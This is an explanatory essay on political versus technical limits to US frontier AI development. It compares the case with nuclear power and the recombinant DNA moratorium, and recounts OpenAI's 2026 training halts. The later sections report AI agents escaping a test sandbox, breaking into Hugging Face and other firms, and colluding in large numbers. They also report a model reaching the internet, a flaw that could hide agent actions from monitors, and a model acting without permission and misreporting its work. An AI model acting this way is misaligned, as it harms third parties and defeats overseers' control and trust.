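# Political and technical limits on frontier AI, and how fast the United States should develop it

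## What would count as a political limit on AI development

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. A handful of companies build nearly all of them, and most are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Their models have steadily improved at writing software, doing mathematics and working for hours without supervision. In 2026 the leaders of some of these companies began saying publicly that AI development might be going too fast.

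A political limit is a stop or slowdown in AI development that comes from law, regulation, permits, elections, public pressure or agreement, while further gains are still technically possible. If development stops or slows because methods, data, chips, power or money no longer yield further gains, the limit is technical.

The US ban on supersonic civil flight over land is a simple example of a political limit. Concorde carried passengers across the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, and it had the range to fly from New York to Los Angeles. But in 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration had barred civil aircraft from breaking the sound barrier over American land, because people underneath hated the noise, so no airline sold that trip at supersonic speed. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to repeal the rule. A president could not have removed Concorde's fuel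 costs by order, and they were so high that airlines might have skipped the route even without the ban.

AI has similar mixed cases. A data center that opens late leaves a company short of computing power whatever the cause, but the limit is technical if a factory can't deliver the transformers and political if a county refused the permit. A company's decision to hold itself back is harder to classify. When OpenAI halted training runs and withheld a model in 2026, it still had the methods to train more capable models. Whether such a halt counts as political depends on how much law, public pressure or agreement with rivals contributed to it.

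Pacing means limiting how soon companies develop models above a given capability, without ending development. A pause is a temporary stop to training or improving frontier models. The best-known call for a pause is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published in March 2023. In it, the institute asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No major lab stopped, and no government imposed a moratorium.

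### Two premises

Politics will slow American AI before technology does only if some authority restricts capability gains while they are still technically possible. If a shortage of memory chips stalled progress, a law passed a year later would not count as a political limit. Petitions would not count either if gains continued for a decade and no authority acted to restrict them.

The two premises also affect each other. Fast progress frightens people, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traces the 2026 push for pacing to alarming disclosures about what new models could do. So evidence of continued gains is also some evidence that restrictions are coming. But fast progress also leaves legislatures less time to act. If Congress needs three years to pass a bill, the models it was written for may be long obsolete by then.

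### Are further gains still available?

Once every leading AI model scores near 100% on a test, the test can no longer rank them. Epoch AI, a research institute, therefore publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score based on at least four results from a pool of more than three dozen tests. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch defined it by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

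Since September 2024 the top score has risen at a steady 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it rises by the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 about every 17 months. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, in September 2024. Models without that feature have gained 6 points a year. GPT-4, the ceiling proposed in the 2023 letter, scores 126. GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, had matched that score by July 2024, and Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026.

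Using longer data, Epoch AI estimates that progress sped up in April 2024, from roughly 8 points a year to roughly 15, though it warns that scores from before 2023 are shaky. Neither rate shows gains running out. But scores have risen in a straight line since late 2024, which means that the public frontier sped up once and then held its new speed.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time people took. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks, on which the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024 (METR, 2026).

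That measure is now hard to interpret. METR (2026) noted in a progress report that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. When a model completes nearly all of them, the task length at which it would succeed half the time lies beyond the longest tasks. With almost no data there to fit a curve, small changes in the assumptions shift the estimate by hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable, and Claude Mythos Preview had reached 16 hours by May 2026. METR also measures some models late and skips others, so a missing estimate is not evidence of a slowdown.

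New releases have kept coming. On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check, in 30 hours. That is Anthropic's own claim, but the testing firm Artificial Analysis also ranked the model first of 74 in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, with a score of 65 against a median of 40.

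### AI that speeds up AI research

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build more capable AI, which then helps build the next. It is "full" when no human takes part. It is relevant to the first premise because it could keep AI improving even if compute (the computing power used to train, study or run models) grew more slowly.

The most detailed outside evidence is about one company, Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a small METR team examined its records on compute, staffing and the test scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the speed-up was 1.9 times (95% confidence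 interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the assessment as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. If that estimate is right, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI assistance.

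The twofold speed-up is less certain than the headlines suggested. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the tests, and Lorica notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may make the models look more capable than they are. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the years before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that METR thinks the true figure could be higher if automation spreads to more of the research.

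Outsiders can't do much to narrow this down, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the decision on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgment. METR has been willing to tell Anthropic it was wrong, which counts in its favor. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the company's earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey.

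Staff surveys give much higher estimates. In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and one person's speed is not the same as the company's. Still, the polls could be consistent with the factor of two. If AI makes half of a lab's work 12 times faster but doesn't speed up the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, the whole job takes 54% of the old time, a speed-up of about 1.8.

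Nobody has shown that AI has permanently doubled the pace of progress. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of the same report had a central estimate just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. In November Anthropic published two statements, within a day of each other, about its threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. The safety document for Mythos 5.2 put that model below the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. In a filing for its share sale, the company declared the threshold met, based on what it expects from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that these statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and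 the other is about where the research is heading. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, argues that Anthropic had no basis for confidence that the model fell short when METR's estimate was only days old.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), thezvi concedes that, judging by released models alone, one can argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once with the Mythos model and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when one includes internal models, which nobody outside the company can test. The evidence supports a real acceleration at one company over about a year, but its size is uncertain.

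A speed-up that feeds itself would have a much larger effect than a one-time speed-up. Suppose each step up in capability takes twice as much research work as the step before. If the last step made the lab one and a half times as fast, the next one takes a third longer, and progress slows even though AI is helping. If the last step made the lab three times as fast, the next one takes a third less time, and later steps keep getting shorter if the pattern continues. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a formal model of this feedback in a July 2026 note for METR. We can't tell which case holds from one year of data from one company, because a one-time speed-up would look the same at first as one that feeds itself.

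### Memory, power, money and the skeptics

Shortages of memory and electricity are serious reasons to expect a technical limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to supply data fast enough that they don't sit idle. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it, new factories take years to build, and by the end of 2025 demand from AI had already pushed memory prices up sharply. Electricity is also scarce. The largest data centers draw about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, connecting a load of that size to the grid can take years, and buyers of gas turbines face long waits.

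Cost may also limit progress. Fable 5.2 is cheaper per word than the version it replaced, but at its highest setting it uses so many words that it was the most expensive of the 73 models whose costs Artificial Analysis compared. An average task cost $26.54 and took about 44 minutes. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI and compute, expects progress to slow for similar reasons. He argues that much of the recent improvement came from letting models use more compute on each answer, and that models learn little per unit of compute with the newer training methods. A company can increase its spending a hundredfold when it starts from a very small amount, but it can't do that many times.

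Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues more fundamentally that making language models bigger won't produce human-level intelligence. He says they learn to predict text and lack the model of the physical world and the ability to plan that such intelligence would need. He may be right, but language models could still improve for years at programming, mathematics and hacking, and those are the gains that worry legislators now.

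Money has so far kept up with costs. Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in the part of 2026 for which he had data. Companies can use more revenue to buy more compute. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that finding because it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the work. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind the finding, as thezvi notes.

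The first premise looks sound for the next year or so and increasingly uncertain after that. Shortages of memory and power seem more likely to slow progress than to end it. If they cut the Epoch index's growth from 14 points a year to 7, that would be a technical limit by the definition used here, but there would still be plenty of gains for a political limit to restrict.

### Who could slow development, and how

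No federal agency licenses the training of AI models the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. Several kinds of American institutions could still change the pace of AI development, though their powers differ greatly in speed and reach.

- Companies decide when to train, how long to test and whether to release, and they can act overnight. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data.) Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company ever saw the original date. The bigger obstacle is competition, since a lab that slows down alone may simply lose its place to a rival.
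- The president and the agencies under him can act without new legislation. Export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad, are one tool, and the government's own purchasing is another. President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950, to make developers report their largest training runs; President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. In 2026 the administration mostly encouraged the companies to police themselves, although Axios describes it as having become an industry gatekeeper of sorts after Anthropic revealed what its Mythos model could do.
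- Congress has the widest power. It could require a license to train a frontier model, set a waiting period, fund inspectors or forbid some kinds of training outright. It could also pass a preemption law, meaning a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same matter, and so remove limits as well as add them. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, and a president can veto what passes.
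- States can regulate companies that do business within their borders, which gives a large state some influence over models that its residents use. Their utility commissions also help decide what a data center pays for electricity and who covers the cost of new power lines.
- Counties and cities control zoning and building permits, and often water. They have no say over what a company trains. They can refuse it a place to put the computers, and local opposition to data centers has made that power matter.
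- Courts act only when somebody sues. They can block a company's conduct, strike down a state law or a federal order, and award damages large enough to change how companies work. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites, and it went on training models.

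## How US politics limited nuclear power and recombinant DNA research

American politics has restricted powerful technologies before. Utilities ordered hundreds of nuclear reactors in the 1960s and 1970s, then stopped ordering them for decades. Recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genes from different organisms, was interrupted for a much shorter time. Scientists halted part of it in 1974, then resumed it under strict rules, most of which were gone by the early 1980s. The evidence that politics stopped nuclear power is mixed, even though it is the more famous of the two examples.

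### Reactor orders collapsed before Three Mile Island

In the 1960s utilities had good reasons to want reactors. Electricity demand was growing about 7% a year, fast enough to double every ten years, and manufacturers sold some of the early plants at fixed prices and took heavy losses on them. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* gives yearly figures for what followed, which add up like this:

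| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders canceled | Construction permits | Full-power licenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–1964 | 22 | 0 | 20 | 14 |
| 1965–1971 | 116 | 0 | 64 | 14 |
| 1972–1974 | 108 | 16 | 45 | 36 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 | 46 | 17 |
| 1979–2003 | 0 | 71 | 2 | 51 |

US orders for nuclear reactors peaked at 42 in 1973, then fell to 28 in 1974 and 4 in 1975. Utilities placed the last two in 1978. On March 28, 1979, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. By then, utilities had canceled 53 of the 124 reactors they would eventually cancel, or 43%. *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013) puts the share at 40% for 1960 to 2010.

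The American reactor fleet kept growing after the accident, from 69 operable reactors at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990, and its output more than doubled, because utilities finished plants they had started in the 1970s. The popular account, that the accident and the rules that followed it ended nuclear construction, is therefore wrong if taken literally. So is the version that Poberejsky and Gex (2024) defend, that the accident halted the fleet's growth. A better argument is that orders would have recovered in the 1980s without the accident. Nobody can test that directly, but it is doubtful given why orders had already stopped.

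### Demand, interest rates and regulation

In *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey attributes nuclear power's troubles mainly to causes other than the accident. After the 1973 oil shock, growth in electricity demand fell from 7% a year to about 3%. Over ten years, a utility needs to double its capacity if demand grows 7% a year, but to add only a third if it grows 3%. Utilities usually aim for 15 to 20% more capacity than peak demand requires. Their excess was 35% in 1975 and stayed between 30 and 41% through 1984, so many of the reactors on order were not needed to meet demand.

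Interest rates also peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981, which badly hurt an industry that borrows for years before it sells any electricity. Builders had also caused some of their own problems. Koomey notes that many started construction with as little as 10% of the design complete, and that they scaled up to larger reactors before they had learned much from the smaller ones.

Regulation also limited nuclear power. A utility needed one permit to build a reactor and a separate license to run it, so it could spend billions of dollars on a plant before learning whether it could operate it. The rules also kept changing during construction. In 1971 a federal appeals court ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to take the environmental effects of each plant seriously. Congress then broke up the commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and the new Nuclear Regulatory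 Commission (NRC) took over regulation in 1975. After Three Mile Island, the NRC issued no operating licenses for the rest of 1979 and demanded changes to equipment, training and emergency plans. Koomey finds that reactors begun in 1973 and 1974 took unusually long to build, perhaps because they were just far enough along in 1979 to need expensive rework.

Jeffrey Heninger makes the strongest case for blaming regulation in *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. He reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build and cost 9 times as much as those begun in the 1960s. He attributes the increases to stricter and stricter safety rules, especially rules that changed during construction. He doesn't claim to know whether activists planned this or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission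 had no incentive to keep costs down.

Other studies make that explanation look incomplete. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found that later plants of a given design cost more than the first, whereas repeated building usually lowers costs. They could trace only some of the excess to changes in safety rules, according to MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.* The think tank IFP cites their finding that 72% of the cost increase in a sample of plants from 1976 to 1988 came from indirect costs, such as paying engineers and managers. IFP blames regulation for much of that, but companies would also need many engineers and managers if they started building with only a tenth of the design finished.

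It's hard to divide the blame between these causes because their effects multiply. Suppose a utility borrows a dollar when construction begins and repays nothing until the plant runs. At 5% interest, it owes $1.34 after six years and $1.80 after twelve. At 15%, it owes $2.31 after six years and $5.35 after twelve. A rule change that adds six years therefore costs 46 cents per dollar borrowed at 5% and $3.04 at 15%. One could blame either the regulator or the interest rate for the larger increase.

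In Heninger's data, construction costs rose in most countries after 1970, with South Korea as the exception, and the NRC can't have caused the increase in France. But costs seem to have risen most in the United States, so American regulation may have made a common problem worse. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), by Congress's auditors at GAO, listed slow regulation and doubts about nuclear power alongside falling demand growth, difficult financing and construction problems. Weak demand and high borrowing costs probably stopped the orders, and politics then made it harder for them to resume. By 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, called nuclear power "an option that no electric utility would seriously consider."

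### One finished reactor that politics did stop

The Shoreham plant on Long Island is a much clearer example of a political limit. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required evacuation plans for the area around each reactor. Suffolk County had no authority over reactor safety, but it refused to take part in Shoreham's plan, arguing that people couldn't get off Long Island in time. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. The NRC licensed the plant for full power in April 1989 anyway. Two months later, after spending more than $5 billion, the plant's owner shut it down under a deal with the state. It never went into commercial service.

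### Permission came back before the reactors did

No company began building a new reactor in the United States between 1977 and 2013, according to the World Nuclear Association's *United States of America*. It's difficult to blame the law for the later part of that gap, because in 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission created a single license to build and operate a plant, and in 2005 Congress added tax credits, loan guarantees and insurance against regulatory delay. By late 2008 companies had announced up to 30 reactors. Then natural gas got cheaper and most of the plans went on hold, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026).

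The NRC reports that it licensed 14 reactors under the new system between 2012 and 2018. Utilities have finished two of them, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Those reactors began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, after severe delays and cost overruns. The owners of two others, in South Carolina, abandoned them partly built in 2017. Existing plants had economic problems too. Of the 13 reactors that closed between 2013 and 2022, seven couldn't compete in their electricity markets, three needed expensive repairs, and three closed under agreements with states. States stepped in to keep 20 others open during the same period.

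Politics now strongly favors nuclear power, but relearning how to build reactors takes much longer than changing policy. In May 2025 President Trump ordered changes at the NRC and set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. In March 2026 the agency approved its first commercial reactor in nearly a decade, TerraPower's plant in Wyoming, and construction began in April (POWER, 2026). It issued a permit for Dow's planned reactor in Texas on November 9 (Patel, 2026, *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase for Dow's Xe-100 HTGR*), about 19 months after the application.

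### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumors in hamsters. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, asked Berg what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people. Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer demonstrated a simple way to copy foreign genes in bacteria, and many other laboratories would soon be able to do similar work.

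In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and on inserting DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses. They also urged caution about putting animal DNA into bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but scientists appear to have complied.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions that were stricter for experiments they guessed were more dangerous. Laboratories would use physical barriers, such as sealed rooms for the riskiest work, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside. A few experiments would remain off limits. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now thought the restrictions were a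 mistake. An activist group called Science for the People objected that scientists shouldn't be writing the rules for their own work.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the Asilomar plan into detailed guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and banned several kinds of experiment. An institution that ignored the guidelines could lose its NIH grants. Private companies that took no federal money had no legal obligation to follow them, though most said they would comply.

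That summer Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Mayor Alfred Vellucci held televised hearings, and in July the city council asked for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 work, which it later extended. The council also appointed a review board of residents, most of whom were not scientists. After months of testimony, the board recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead with some extra precautions. The council wrote these precautions into an ordinance in February. Unlike the NIH guidelines, the ordinance also covered private companies.

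Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA research in 1977 and 1978, but scientists lobbied hard against them and none passed. Meanwhile, the feared hazards did not appear. Experts in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain of E. coli was very unlikely to turn into a germ that could cause an epidemic, and laboratories reported no outbreaks. NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1979 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. In 1982 the Food and Drug Administration approved human insulin made by bacteria. Cambridge, Massachusetts, later became one of the world's largest biotechnology centers.

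Scientists could restart recombinant DNA research quickly because they had stopped only a small part of the field. They also had a practical alternative to a ban, since a nervous committee could require more containment instead of rejecting an experiment. Each month of safe experiments provided more evidence about the risk. Stopping also cost little, because a biologist who postponed an experiment kept her laboratory, staff and grant, whereas a utility with a half-built reactor had to keep paying interest. The scientists who called the halt wanted to resume, and they helped write the conditions for doing so.

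Very little money was at stake in 1974 either, but that changed quickly. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's Harvard team took its human insulin experiment to a British military laboratory, because American rules required stricter containment for human genes than its own laboratory had. Genentech, then a two-year-old company, produced human insulin first, using genes synthesized by chemists, which the rules treated more leniently. If Berg had called for a moratorium in 1978, he would have been asking companies to stop competing to develop a valuable drug.

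### AI Impacts on technologies that people chose not to pursue

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects similar cases, in which somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because it would harm others. As of October 2023, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed three investigated cases: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and trials that infect volunteers to test vaccines. Recombinant DNA wasn't among them.

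The main conclusion of *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations* is that social norms can hold back very valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce them. Scientists have unusual influence early on. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on geoengineering rose more than twentyfold within two years. Accidents affect politics for decades. Regulators tend to be cautious because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good. Restricting a technology's use can also slow its development, since companies that build fewer reactors learn less about building them cheaply.

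These cases show that such restraint is possible, but not how often it works, because the project selected technologies that people had resisted. The nuclear case also depends on the disputed history above. Heninger's estimate that different regulation could have saved Americans $16 billion a year on electricity assumes that they could have built reactors at South Korean prices, about a quarter of American ones. If much of the gap comes from construction practice, better rules alone wouldn't close it. AI Impacts also has doubts, because it's often unclear who would have captured the value that society gave up. A utility can't bill people for the cleaner air they get from a reactor, so its incentive to build one was smaller than the full benefit to society.

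### Which lessons apply to AI

AI companies can charge for most of what they sell, and this is the biggest difference from nuclear power. Utilities were losing interest in reactors before Three Mile Island, so new restrictions met little resistance from buyers, but demand for AI is growing quickly. A reader commenting on the forum post *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* adds that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and break even a few years later, which makes it harder to win political support for regulation. A political limit on AI would have to overcome much stronger commercial pressure than the limits on reactors did.

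Visible accidents would probably affect the politics of AI as they did the politics of nuclear power. Three Mile Island released little radiation, but its political effects were large because it was a specific event that frightened people living nearby. The incidents behind OpenAI's halted training runs in 2026 were harder for ordinary people to picture. An AI accident that shut down a hospital or a power grid would be easier to understand, and legislators might react as quickly as they did in 1979. Their reaction could still be misdirected, as AI Impacts thinks much of the reaction to Chernobyl was.

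Data centers are only partly comparable to reactors as large fixed sites that opponents can block. Frontier AI needs enormous data centers, and local governments can refuse permits for them, much as Suffolk County refused to plan an evacuation. But a reactor has to be near the people who use its electricity, while a model trained in Texas can serve customers in New York. AI Impacts adds that a reactor is easy to recognize, whereas inspectors might struggle to tell a data center that trains AI from one that updates a search engine. Existing sites can also keep improving. American reactors produced about a third more electricity in 2003 than in 1990, despite there being eight fewer of them, because operators learned to keep them running. AI researchers who couldn't get new data centers would likewise look for ways to do more with the old ones.

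The small number of frontier companies is the best reason to take recombinant DNA seriously as a precedent. Eleven scientists could credibly ask their whole field to stop in 1974, and the heads of five or six companies could do something similar now. But NIH could back up the scientists' agreement by withdrawing grants. No agency could do the same for an agreement among AI companies, because private investors who want returns pay for frontier training runs.

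Foreign rivals make coordination on AI even harder. France's reactors didn't make American ones less useful, so the United States gave up little by falling behind. In genetics, researchers from the leading countries attended Asilomar, and most then worked under broadly similar rules at home. If the most capable AI model brings military or economic power, the United States would give up much more by halting development while China continued.

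Limits on AI may also have to be more complete than limits on nuclear power. AI Impacts notes that the danger from nuclear power grows roughly with the number of plants, so blocking most of them removes most of the danger. But if one powerful AI system could cause a global catastrophe, a rule that stopped nine out of ten developers might not be enough.

A short AI pause would be easy to undo because companies would keep their chips and most of their researchers, as biologists kept their laboratories when they paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974. However, idle chips cost far more than a postponed experiment. A pause of many years would be more like the long gap in US reactor construction, because researchers would find other work and investors would put their money elsewhere.

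## OpenAI's halted training runs and the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI halted some of its research in response. It halted more in September, after another model got onto the internet, and then decided not to release a new model called GPT-6.1 Astra. No law required OpenAI to halt the research or withhold the model. The halts resemble the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 open letter, but they lasted days or weeks, and OpenAI kept launching products during them.

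### The Hugging Face incident

From July 11 to 13, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. They also got into Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, according to Axios. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. It said so publicly the next day.

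METR investigated the agents' behavior and published its findings in August. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Axios describes the break-in as an attempt to score higher on the test, while METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and said it forced the company to pause training.

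### What stopped and what continued

Most of the halts affected either reinforcement learning (RL) or inference. RL is a later stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. Inference means running an existing model. OpenAI described the first three halts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026).

| When | What OpenAI stopped | What continued | How the halt ended |
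|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | Inference in research clusters, where frontier models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet | Inference without those tools | OpenAI restored work case by case over several weeks |
| Two weeks, announced August 18 | RL training of the latest models intended for release | Other research and customer products | OpenAI tightened security and extended its monitoring |
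| Until August 28 | The largest planned frontier RL run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | OpenAI restarted the run |
| September 20 to October 1 | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for the most capable models | Sales and launches of other models | OpenAI fixed security flaws and barred internet access |
| Announced September 28 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Releases of smaller models | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 |

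OpenAI had a second reason for the August halts. On August 7 it determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its policy on dangerous capabilities. It then required its strictest security for all Astra work. As of August 18, OpenAI still had to move a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs to more secure systems, and it was moving safety research first.

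OpenAI also admitted that it hadn't been monitoring every run in which models used tools. Under the new rules, automated monitors watch all RL training and evaluation in which its stronger models use tools, and staff get an urgent alert about any likely breach of a critical security boundary. They are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

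### The September pause

On September 20, a research model that was supposed to work offline got limited internet access during training and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the alert was of the most serious kind, staff took about five times as long as the August rules allowed.

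OpenAI disclosed the incident on September 25, along with a much wider pause. The Associated Press instead linked that pause to summer incidents in which OpenAI agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI's announcement covered "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, so it is unclear whether training without tools also stopped. The company later said it had resumed RL training and internal inference. It didn't mention pretraining, so that may never have stopped.

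The pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that time, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI says it found no easy way for agents to escape undetected by its monitors. It fixed the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, cut off internet access and resumed training on October 1.

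OpenAI set the conditions for restarting and judged for itself whether it had met them. The public learned of the restart about three weeks later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In the same week, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published findings from a pilot review earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

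OpenAI seems to want a more formal process. Three days before the restart, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of full, evidence-based argument used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI conceded that it would be hard to make a safety case as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behavior emerges at each level of capability.

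### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, but withheld it over safety concerns. OpenAI designed the model to do long, difficult jobs with little human help. In internal tests, it sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe. It also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, and in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

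Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She described a trade-off. Models can be "lazy" and give up when a task gets hard. OpenAI had made this one more persistent, but a more persistent model may also keep going when it should stop and ask.

It is not obvious exactly where OpenAI sets that bar. On the day the decision became public, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on tests of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor that OpenAI had begun releasing on September 3. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release version completed a simulated attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). OpenAI was selling one model with a tendency to exceed its instructions while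 it withheld the next for a similar fault, although the comparison isn't quite fair because the public version has those safeguards.

### Anthropic's halts in the same summer

Anthropic had similar problems. On July 30 it disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). An RL environment is a set of tasks and tools a model practices on, so Anthropic could pause the higher-risk ones and keep using the rest.

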